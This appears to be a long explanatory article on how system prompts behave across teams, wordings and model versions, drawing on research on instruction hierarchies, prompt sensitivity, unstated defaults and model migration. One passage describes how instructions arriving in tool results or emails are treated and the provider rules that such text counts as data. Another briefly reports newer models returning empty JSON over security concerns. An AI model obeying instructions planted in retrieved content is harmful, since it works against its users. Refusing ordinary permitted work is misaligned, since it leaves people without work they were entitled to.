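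The travel assistant's seven rules and one request from a traveller make 28 pairs of instructions that could conflict. Ranking by source can decide only the seven pairs that include the traveller's request, because the other 21 are between rules from the same source.

OpenAI has a tie-break, but its wording leaves this case unclear. In one sentence of the Model Spec, an instruction yields to "a later instruction at the same authority", while the fuller explanation refers to an instruction in a later *message*. Under the first wording, the personal-data rule takes precedence if the safety section comes after the brand section, so a colleague could reverse the outcome by reordering the prompt without changing either rule. Under the second, the tie-break doesn't apply within a single system prompt.

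The company could avoid the ambiguity by sending each team's section as a separate developer message, which OpenAI permits. The last team's message would then override the others in every conflict, even if its rule were trivial. Putting the tone guide in a user message would rank it below the legal team's rules, but a traveller could then override it with a later message.

Anthropic is more wary of loosening rules than of tightening them, which would probably favour the personal-data rule, since leaving a name out is the more cautious choice. This helps less when the three-options rule conflicts with the length limit, because neither is obviously more cautious.

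Model providers could also train models to follow more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for training five ranks and notes that no earlier published method went beyond three or four. But extra ranks would settle disputes between teams only if they matched the company's priorities, and a provider training a general-purpose model can't know whether the legal team outranks the brand team at a particular travel company.

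### Text whose rank depends on how it arrives

Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction's rank depends on the message it is in and may have little to do with who wrote it. The supplier's description of the flight-search tool is in a system or developer message, so it has at least the developer's rank. But the fare conditions that the same tool returns have no authority.

Parts of the same skill can rank differently. Its name and short description have the developer's rank if they appear in the developer's message. But if the model loads the full instructions by opening a file, they rank at the bottom because they arrive as a tool result. An AGENTS.md file also ranks at the bottom if the agent opens it with a tool, and higher if the software pastes it into a developer message. The programmer who wrote the file presumably wants the agent to follow it either way.

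In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions it found while browsing or using tools, and they listed this rule as something to refine. OpenAI relaxed it in October 2025. Its models may now sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, if that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The change is sensible for a project's own instruction file, but it leaves the file without a fixed rank, so its author can't be sure in advance which other instructions it will override.

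Anthropic's rules raise a similar problem for teams that isolate a module by running it in a separate session. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not commands, and they apply this to whatever one Claude session returns to another. If the legal team's module runs separately and returns "state that this fare is non-refundable", the main session should take that into account but isn't bound by it, so the refund-terms rule would still need to be in the main system prompt.

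The same text can be an instruction in one conversation and data in another. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which someone outside a company asks when its next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is content to report. If the user wants the assistant to reply to the emails, the question becomes a request to disclose the date, which conflicts with the company's rule against sharing project details with outsiders.

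### Priorities that don't form a single order

Ranking instructions by source assumes that priorities have a single order and that this order stays the same. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* questions both assumptions using a *priority graph*. Each instruction or value is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if the model favours A over B in a given context. Ranking by source is the simple case, in which the arrows form a line from the system prompt to the user's instructions and then to retrieved text.

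Which of two instructions should take priority can depend on the context. A novelist may want creativity ahead of factual accuracy, while a researcher wants accuracy first. In the travel assistant, a warning about a war should probably override the 100-word limit, but a note about pickpockets probably shouldn't, so a fixed order between warnings and the word limit would get one of these cases wrong.

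The arrows can also form a loop. Suppose the assistant shortens a travel warning to stay within the length limit, exceeds the limit to make room for a warm greeting, and drops the warm greeting when it has to give a warning. Somebody could defend each choice, but together they amount to

warning > tone > length limit > warning

and no set of ranks can satisfy that, because the warning would have to rank above itself. When all three rules apply, the model will still write something, but the results for each pair don't reveal which rule will give way.

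The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often loops occur. The consistent choices in Vasileva's impossible prompts suggest stable priorities, at least for simple rules. But a model can be consistent on every pair of rules and still have a loop among three rules.

A developer could look for loops by testing every pair in a group of conflicting rules and examining the results three rules at a time. If the model's preferences were random, a quarter of the groups of three would form loops, because two of the eight possible sets of results for three rules are loops. A share near zero would mean that the model already applies something close to a single order in that context, though not necessarily the one the company wants.

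## How wording and layout change the result

Prompts can produce inconsistent results even when none of their instructions conflict. The travel company's legal team could write "Whenever an answer gives a price, state the cancellation and refund terms for that booking" or "Prices must always come with the booking's cancellation and refund terms". A colleague would treat these as the same rule, but the model receives different tokens, so its answer may differ. *Prompt sensitivity* is the variation in a model's output or score when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

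### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest measure is the *spread*, the gap between the best and the worst wording. Let *y*(*q*, *w*) be 1 if the model answers question *q* correctly under wording *w*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

spread = highest average of *y* under any one wording − lowest average of *y* under any one wording

Suppose a company tries two models on the same ten questions, with three wordings of one rule.

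| | Correct, wording 1 | Correct, wording 2 | Correct, wording 3 | Spread | Questions whose result changes | Wording's share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 9 | 8 | 5 | 40 points | 4 | 45% |
| Model B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 points | 9 | 95% |

Model A is ahead under wordings 1 and 2, and Model B is ahead under wording 3. A company that tested only one wording could choose either model, depending on which wording it used.

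Model B scores seven out of ten under every wording, but it is less consistent than Model A. It fails questions 1 to 3 under wording 1, questions 4 to 6 under wording 2, and questions 7 to 9 under wording 3, so its result changes on nine of the ten questions. Model A always passes questions 1 to 5, always fails question 10, and fails a few of the others as the wording gets worse.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that detects this. They split the variance of *y* into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to the same question getting different results under different wordings:

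wording's share = average over questions of Var(*y* across wordings) / Var(*y* overall)

If a model passes a question under a fraction *p* of the wordings, the variance for that question is *p*(1 − *p*). Model B passes nine of the ten questions under two out of three wordings, so each of those nine has a variance of 2/9, and the average over all ten is 0.2. The model's overall variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so wording accounts for 95% of the variance.

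In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) examines how much of the inconsistency a fixed ranking of wordings could explain. Such a ranking explains all of it for Model A, where wording 1 is never worse than the others, but none of it for Model B, where the best wording depends on the question. Across 11 test sets and four small models, a fixed ranking could not explain an average of 54% of the inconsistency. If that holds more widely, a company can't solve the problem by standardizing on the best phrasing.

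Both measures have a weakness. The spread depends on the two most extreme wordings, so it tends to grow as experimenters try more of them. The variance share includes any random variation between runs, unless experimenters run each wording several times.

### From formatting quirks in old models to *Brittlebench*

Sclar and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023, when they changed only separators, capital letters and spacing and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. In a 2024 paper, Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test instances, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models performed best. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and 76 points was the most extreme case, so neither result is a guide to what a developer should expect today.

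The more recent *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues at Meta, revised October 2026) alters the questions in standard tests without changing the correct answers. The researchers misspelled, split or merged words, put stray characters around the question, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A judge model checked the riskiest kinds of change and found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information.

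The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters | Added text | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
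| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did the least damage to most models, which is encouraging for developers whose prompts differ only in phrasing. GPT-5 was an exception, though it ran with almost no reasoning. The paraphrases may have been easy to handle because a language model wrote them. The typo condition is harsh because every word had a 50% chance of being a candidate for misspelling, and few system prompts contain that many errors.

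A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure doesn't include GPT-5 or Claude, and it includes swaps between two nearly tied models. Quotation marks and blank lines around the question changed the ranking most.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each version ran only once. The shares also sound larger than their practical effect. If a model's accuracy is *a* and wording's share is *s*, the chance that two randomly drawn wordings give different results on the same question is

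2 × *s* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

A model with 90% accuracy and a share of 25% changes its result on 4.5% of questions. With 60% accuracy and a share of 50%, it does so on 24%. A capable model can therefore have a sizeable share and still change its result on few questions.

Small changes can also compound. On Qwen3-8B, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either did alone, and their order also affected accuracy. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but only slightly reduced the loss from typos and similar changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

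### A single character between examples

Prompts often include worked examples with a separator between them. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, such as a new line, a comma or "#", and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap between the best and worst separators was 16 to 29 points for four open models and 46 points for GPT-4o. By choosing the separator, they could put any of the open model families they compared in first place.

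The GPT-4o result shows that a spread can depend heavily on one bad separator. The model's accuracy was 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", but it averaged 69% across all 30 separators. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance between them. On an easier science exam, ARC-Challenge, the open models' spreads were only 2 to 10 points.

A separator shows a model where one example ends and the next begins, and a poor one seems to make the examples harder to use. In a dictionary look-up task, using a new line instead of a space as the separator increased Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the relevant entry by 25%. Adding a line that named the separator raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 28 points, depending on the model and test. Training a small model on randomly varied separators didn't help.

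The models date from 2024, and the experiment tested examples, so it provides little evidence about rules. The result matters for shared prompts because two teams may well format their examples differently. If one team separates its examples with a character that the other uses inside its own, the boundaries between examples become ambiguous.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports smaller effects from rewording medical exam questions. GPT-3.5 gave valid responses to 99% of the original questions, 96% after word substitutions and 94% after changes to sentence structure. This is weak evidence because the models are old, the sample was 100 questions, and some substitutions changed the meaning. For example, one replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

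In one of Alkaeed's cases, a change of vocabulary interfered with a format rule. The prompt described a patient and asked for JSON with the labels "answer" and "explanation". After the change, the model still gave the right diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is". A program looking for the field "answer" would find nothing, though a doctor reading the reply would hardly notice the difference.

### Ten versions of the same request

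In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that are more like the rules in a system prompt than questions with one correct answer are. They took the 541 prompts in IFEval, whose rules a program can check, and wrote nine variants of each. Three reworded the prompt, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a detail of the rule or the task. A model scored a point only if it passed the original and all nine variants.

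GPT-5, the best of 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts and passed all ten versions of a prompt in 78.4% of cases. For the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the score fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. These are losses of 17.5 and 35.8 percentage points, which Dong and colleagues report as relative falls of 18.3% and 61.8%.

Much of this drop comes from changes to the requirements rather than the wording. One variant changes "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is a harder rule. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, a loss of 5.5 points.

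The product rule also predicts that a model's pass rate will fall as it has to pass more tests, here to 85% for four versions and 66% for ten. GPT-5 scored higher in both cases because its failures clustered on the same difficult prompts. To find out how much of the remaining loss comes from the wording, an experimenter would have to compare it with the loss from repeated runs of a single version.

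Small changes to a rule can matter to a developer even if they slightly change its meaning. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in steps of ten. Many prompts that had passed with "at most 600" words could fail with "at most 610", although the new limit is looser.

### No layout works best everywhere

Developers must also choose whether to write their rules as bullet points, paragraphs or a table. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested this choice by asking five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Eliav presented the same rules in Markdown (text with symbols for headings and bullets), plain text, prose or a table, and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message.

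Follow rates for Markdown and plain text were mostly within about two points of each other, consistent with Lin and Liu's test, which detected no format effect. The clearest difference was in Qwen 35B, whose follow rate was 4.8 points higher with plain text at 160 rules. The number of rules mattered far more than the layout. With 10 rules, the models followed all of them in 59 to 94% of answers, but with 80 rules they did so in at most 2%.

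With 80 rules, Gemini Flash's follow rate was 11 points lower for prose than for plain text and 15 points lower for a table, while the other models' rates barely changed. An average over the five models would have hidden this drop. Many of Gemini Flash's failed replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules.

The position of the rules mattered at least as much as their format. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the follow rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the rate by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. A team that moved its rules based on a test with Claude Haiku would lower the follow rate on Gemini Flash.

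The format of reference material had a larger effect, but only in very long prompts. Eliav gave models a catalogue of invented places and creatures and asked them for facts from it. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every format worked almost perfectly. At the 128,000-token size, Claude Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly from plain text and 82 to 87% from the other formats. At the 512,000-token size, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, asked three times, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Format also affects cost, since the catalogue took 26% more tokens in Markdown than in plain text and 37% more as a table.

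*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) similarly found no consistent best position for a block of definitions in the system prompt. GPT-4.1 was more accurate with the block at the end than at the start (88.8% against 83.8%), while GPT-5.4 was more accurate with it at the start (93.8% against 90.0%). The paper calls position and format minor compared with its main subject, whether definitions belong in the prompt or in a separate description of the output. But putting the definitions in a JSON code block instead of prose lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.5 points.

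### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have exaggerated how much a prompt's wording affects results by marking answers too rigidly. If the expected answer is "B" and the model writes out the text of option B instead, a strict program marks the answer wrong. Rewording a prompt can then seem to make the model less able when it has only changed how the model phrases its answer.

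One study tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates, and compared the usual automatic scoring with a judge model that knew the correct answer. For the small model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the usual scoring was based on which option the model rated as most probable, not on a written answer. Accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

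Automatic scoring was about as stable as the judge model on mathematics problems, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, so a judge isn't essential. The judge also had an easier task here, comparing answers with known solutions, than in the test by Harada and colleagues, where GPT-4o checked ten instructions and greatly overestimated how often answers followed format rules. People who marked a sample largely agreed with the judge.

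Even with that human marking, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was almost half. Hua and colleagues take the consistent results on the other 73% of all questions as a sign that wording matters little.

These results can be put on the same scale as *Brittlebench*. Hua and colleagues report a standard measure of agreement between the templates, Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 1 when they always agree. With 12 templates,

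wording's share = (11/12) × (1 − κ)

This gives 19 to 30% for the six sets of questions, compared with more than 25% for the commercial models in *Brittlebench*. Better scoring removes the large swings in average accuracy but leaves moderate inconsistency on individual questions, similar to Model B's.

The objection applies less to Dong and colleagues' results, because a program that counts words measures what the rule requires. It also matters less to developers whose software reads the model's output. If a model puts a correct diagnosis under the wrong label, a researcher can treat that as a scoring error, but a hospital's software would miss the diagnosis.

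Stronger models seem steadier on the whole. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten of Dong and colleagues' versions in 71% of cases, compared with 57% for its predecessor of the same size, and GPT-5 did better than either. In *Brittlebench*, the average loss was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5 lost more than Qwen3-32B, and Su and colleagues found that the larger Llama was about as sensitive to separators as the smaller one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, so these figures may overstate the problem for their successors.

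### Training a model to ignore wording

A company that trains models can try to remove the sensitivity to wording by training on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh examined why this helps less than expected. At each training step, software calculates how to adjust every parameter to make the right answer more likely. These adjustments form a *gradient*, and each wording produces its own. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients, as training normally does, cancelled about a fifth of their size.

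Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments for each wording. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining adjustments and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three wordings produce adjustments of +4, +3 and −2 for a parameter after this first step, the ordinary average is about 1.7, while Prompt-TIES uses 3.5.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks and wordings. On the two smallest models, with about a billion parameters or fewer, Prompt-TIES and a close variant cut the variance between wordings of the same question roughly in half, lowering the standard deviation by about 30%. The gap between the best and worst wording overall hardly narrowed.

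The method needs memory for one gradient per wording instead of one in total, and it made Llama 3.2 1B somewhat less accurate. It had no clear advantage on the two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained with a less resource-intensive technique that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Simply shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but it didn't reliably make the models more consistent.

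A consistent answer can still be wrong. Sadrieh looked closely at six questions on which ordinary training gave very mixed results. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong. Developers who rent a model can't use Prompt-TIES, because it requires retraining the model.

### Two developers who write the same rule

Suppose the legal team and a colleague on another product each write their own version of the refund-terms rule. Dong and colleagues' rewordings are the closest match. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, and passed both the original and one rewording in 93.3% of cases, so in 2.6% of cases it followed the original but not the rewording. If the reverse is equally common, the two versions give different results about 5% of the time. Some of those differences would appear even between two runs of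 the same wording.

The two developers could each measure a 96% success rate and conclude that their versions are interchangeable. To see the difference, they would have to run both versions on the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Even then, they couldn't choose one wording for every question if the better wording often depends on the question, as it did in Sadrieh's tests.

They should also check that they have written the same rule. "Refund terms apply" arguably satisfies "mention the refund terms" but not "state the refund terms", although the two instructions look like paraphrases. If the assistant follows each version faithfully, the travellers will get different information, even if the model is completely insensitive to wording changes that preserve meaning.

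## Why a prompt that works on one model fails on another

Two teams can also use identical prompts and get different products, because their assistants run on different models. The travel assistant's rules don't require it to answer in the traveller's language, mention visa requirements, or suggest hotels near the places the traveller wants to visit. If it does these things anyway, they are *defaults*, behaviours that the model learned in training and shows unless the prompt overrides them. The prompt therefore specifies only part of the assistant's behaviour. The rest comes from defaults, which change when the company changes models.

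A model's defaults also affect what a written instruction does. Suppose "keep it short" makes any model write a third less than usual. A model that would have written 240 words about three flights writes 160, which may be what the product team wanted. A terser model that would have written 120 words writes 80, and may leave out the refund terms. Developers often add lines like this after seeing an answer they dislike, so a prompt fills up with corrections for one model's defaults. The essayist Gwern, in *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't do even simple copyediting, when the cause turned out to be an old ChatGPT system prompt.

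### What models do without being told

An *unspecified requirement* is something the developer needs from the output but has not written in the prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such requirements anyway. They compiled 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. About a third of the 60 came from existing prompts. GPT-4o proposed the others, either by listing ways an answer might go wrong or by examining smaller models' answers. Three people reviewed the proposals for each task, and the team kept those that at least one reviewer considered important.

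Each test prompt stated ten consecutive requirements from a task's list of 20 and left out the rest. The experimenters moved the starting point along the list so that every requirement appeared equally often. A program or a judge model then checked the answers against all 20 requirements. On a sample, the judge model's verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

The experimenters ran these prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for o3-mini, at 44.7%, and varied a lot by type of requirement.

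| Type of requirement | Cases in which models met it at least 98% of the time, unstated |
| --- | --- |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| All | 41.1% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

A conditional requirement, such as a visa reminder for trips abroad, applies only in some situations. The 22.9% figure probably makes the models look better than they are, because the experimenters told the judge to count a requirement as met wherever it didn't apply. A model that never mentioned visas would therefore pass on every domestic trip.

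The existing prompts mostly stated things that the models would have done anyway. Only 14.3% of the requirements taken from them were conditional, compared with 40% of the full list. This would make sense if developers write prompts by trying a few examples and fixing what looks wrong. A developer would notice a missing visa reminder only if one of the examples was a trip abroad.

Unstated requirements were also more sensitive to the rest of the prompt. The rate at which models met them had a standard deviation of 8.9 points between prompts, more than twice that for stated requirements. Editing a module that doesn't mention visas can therefore change how often visa reminders appear, and the team making the edit would see no line about visas reminding them to check.

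### What an update changes

Yang and colleagues also ran the prompts on three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and on three successive versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They chose these versions to imitate an update that a developer might not notice. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Results fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text, and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

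Most prompts leave many requirements unstated, and the 5.9% rate applies to each one. If the drops were independent, a prompt with ten unstated requirements would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.941¹⁰) of a large drop in at least one of them at each update. For ten stated requirements, the chance would be about 26%. Stating a requirement makes it safer, but some stated requirements also got much worse.

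Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's behaviour was changing over time. In the same year, Ma, Yang and Kästner argued that because vendors sometimes alter models without notice, developers would have to rethink regression testing, which checks that what worked before a change still works after it.

Newer work has found the same thing for tasks with a definite answer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether search results were relevant. With the prompt unchanged, Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had got right. One of the two prompts in the study led to much higher rates of such regressions than the other in nearly every model family.

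A higher average can hide such losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal, such as the new model's low confidence, that would identify the questions a model answered worse after an update. The best signal differed between multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, and no single one worked everywhere.

### Why writing everything down is no cure

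Stating every requirement in the prompt does not fully solve the problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when given many at once. When Yang and colleagues gave models one requirement at a time, the models followed it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Other tests that add instructions cumulatively also find this kind of decline. A few of the requirements conflicted, but some of the largest drops had no obvious conflict to explain them. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, and Llama's rate of mentioning whether transport was available fell by 63.9%.

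A rough calculation shows when a requirement is worth stating. GPT-4o's average score fell by about 14 points as the number of stated requirements rose from 1 to 19, or about 0.8 points for each addition. At that rate, adding the nineteenth lowers the scores on the other 18 by a total of about 14 points. Stating a requirement raised the score on that requirement by 22.6 points on average, which outweighs the loss if all the requirements matter equally. But if the model already meets a requirement 98% of the time, stating it can gain at most two points, so the prompt is better without it.

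A developer could try to state only the requirements a model would otherwise miss, and Yang and colleagues built software to select them. But the resulting list is suited to one model, because it leaves out whatever that model does by default, and a replacement model may not do those things.

The percentages are out of date, because the models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones follow more instructions at once. The experimenters also assembled their prompts from lists instead of taking them from working products. But the dilemma arises because extra instructions do some harm and defaults differ between models, and vendors' advice for their 2026 models suggests that both are still true.

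### Moving a prompt to another model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, define the loss from reusing a prompt as

transfer gap = new model's score with the old model's best prompt − new model's score with its own best prompt

This gap can never be positive, since no prompt can beat the new model's best one. It measures how much better the new model could do with another prompt. A company switching models may care more about whether its product gets worse, which means comparing the new model's results with the old model's. The results on five programming tests can be used for both comparisons. For the "adapted" columns, software rewrote GPT-4o's prompt for the new model.

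| Test | GPT-4o, own prompt | o3, GPT-4o's prompt | o3, adapted prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o's prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, adapted prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 91% | 92% | 97% | 69% | 80% |
| MBPP | 80% | 78% | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| APPS | 12% | 33% | 36% | 10% | 11% |
| xCodeEval | 37% | 66% | 75% | 21% | 25% |
| CodeContests | 5% | 49% | 56% | 20% | 24% |

A company that switched from GPT-4o to the stronger o3 without changing its prompt would have scored higher on four of the five tests. Adapting the prompt would have added another 5.5 points on average. Switching to Llama, which might be cheaper, would have lost 22 points on HumanEval, and adapting the prompt would have recovered half of them. The other half were presumably lost because Llama is a weaker model. Some of the numbers look odd. GPT-4o scored 5% on CodeContests, far below Llama's 20% with the same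 prompt. Llama's 68.7% on HumanEval is also the exact figure that Wang and colleagues report for a prompt optimised for GPT-5.

Ordinary users can also miss some of the benefits of a better model if they keep their old prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments with 3,750 participants. On a task with a clear goal and fixed criteria, about half of the improvement from a better model came from changes people made to their prompts.

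A real migration went more smoothly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The prompt requires the model to answer only from supplied documents, use XML (a format with labelled tags), and flag questions it can't answer. Two candidate models, both from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, couldn't produce the XML consistently. A third, Qwen3-32B, could once the prompt included examples.

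Of the nine models that remained, six gave correct answers more often than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets. Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt for one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools. None of the new versions was clearly better, and the team concluded that the original prompt "generalizes surprisingly well across models". But Claude 3 Haiku was a small, old model, so a stronger replacement could beat it even if the prompt suited the replacement less well. The test sets were also too small to detect modest differences.

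The failures with XML fit a pattern described in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon. The researchers used prompts that extract facts, such as a laptop's screen size, from product listings. They divided each prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output, and the conventions of a particular vendor. They conclude that the task meaning transfers reliably between models, while the output structure and vendor conventions need changes. With text-only input, adapting the structure and conventions raised F1 by only 0.5 to 1.5 points on three Nova models. The researchers kept the task meaning section fixed throughout, so they don't know whether rewriting it would have helped.

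Format problems can also arise because models differ in what content they will generate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which a prompt asked for JSON but lacked some of the data. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but three newer Claude models returned it empty because of security concerns. A program that expects filled-in fields would break after that upgrade, though many developers might prefer the newer behaviour.

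Prompts tuned by software to raise one model's score transfer less predictably. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on whether one text follows from another, giving each model the system prompts tuned for the others. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and the models gave the same answer as before 90.4% of the time. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), one model's tuned prompt improved all seven other models on chess puzzles. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest benefit of all on its own model but made five of the seven others worse.

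*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closest to isolating the role of defaults. Researchers shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as possible without making a given model fail, then tried the short versions on five other models. The versions for three of the models produced valid output on four of five others, but the version for Qwen2.5-32B failed on all five because they needed words that Qwen did not.

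Models do share some preferences. *S2LPP* (2025) found, across fourteen models, that small and large ones tended to do better with the same prompts on question answering, consistently enough for a small model to choose prompts for a large one. Together, the results suggest that a plain description of a task usually still works on another model. The output format and any wording meant to fix or exploit one model's quirks are more likely to fail.

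### What vendors tell developers to rewrite

OpenAI's *Prompt migration guide* for its 2025 model GPT-4.1 told developers to make each instruction explicit. For example, "Do not include irrelevant information" became a rule listing what to include and what to leave out. By contrast, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to set old prompts aside and start from the smallest prompt that does the job, because instructions that helped earlier models can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. Developers may also need to add instructions, such as a request for warmth in a customer-facing product, because the model is more direct by default.

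A request for brevity that corrects one model's wordiness may be unnecessary for a newer model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that instructions such as "Be concise" can make answers too brief, because the model already writes less than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to revisit such instructions again. The travel assistant's 100-word limit is less likely to cause this problem because it sets a target length instead of asking for less than the model usually writes.

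According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic advises developers to remove requests to check work from prompts for Claude Opus 5, because the model already checks its own work and does so excessively when told to.

Other instructions can stop working or have an unrelated effect. On Claude Fable 5.1, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says this no longer works on Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Reasoning counts towards the output limit, so a request with a low limit can now end before the model has written any answer. A developer might also tell a model to explain its internal reasoning in its reply, to make answers more transparent. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that this can trigger a refusal, after which an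 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may take over.

The software around a model can change too. OpenAI notes that, starting with GPT-6.2, one of its interfaces places the text in the "instructions" field after the rest of the input. A developer who changes only the model's name may therefore also reorder the prompt, and Eliav found in tests that moving rules within a prompt helped some models and hurt others.

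### Keeping a prompt working for ten years

Reiter's biggest worry about building systems out of prompts is maintenance, which accounts for most of the lifetime cost of successful software. Reiter doubts that anyone knows how to maintain a prompt while vendors change and retire the models it runs on. A prompt that worked well on the retired GPT-4 may not work on GPT-5.4.

*AI Assurance* (2026) puts the life of a model at 12 to 18 months from general release, so a product that has to last ten years would go through about seven to ten models. Verint has more than a dozen products built on language models and faces a replacement roughly every 12 months. A single customer question may pass through several model calls, such as a safety check, a query rewrite and the answer itself, and the team has to retest each one after each replacement.

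Reiter adds that many people who build with prompts don't care about this, because a flawed system is still far better than none. The concern applies to complex systems that need thorough testing and years of upkeep.

One reply is that better models need fewer instructions, which leaves less to maintain. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt included an instruction to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. This rule prevented many bad comments by older models but was wrong for some tasks, since complicated code may need a longer explanation. The new prompt has an instruction to match the surrounding code instead. OpenAI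 also found that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, though it warns that results will vary.

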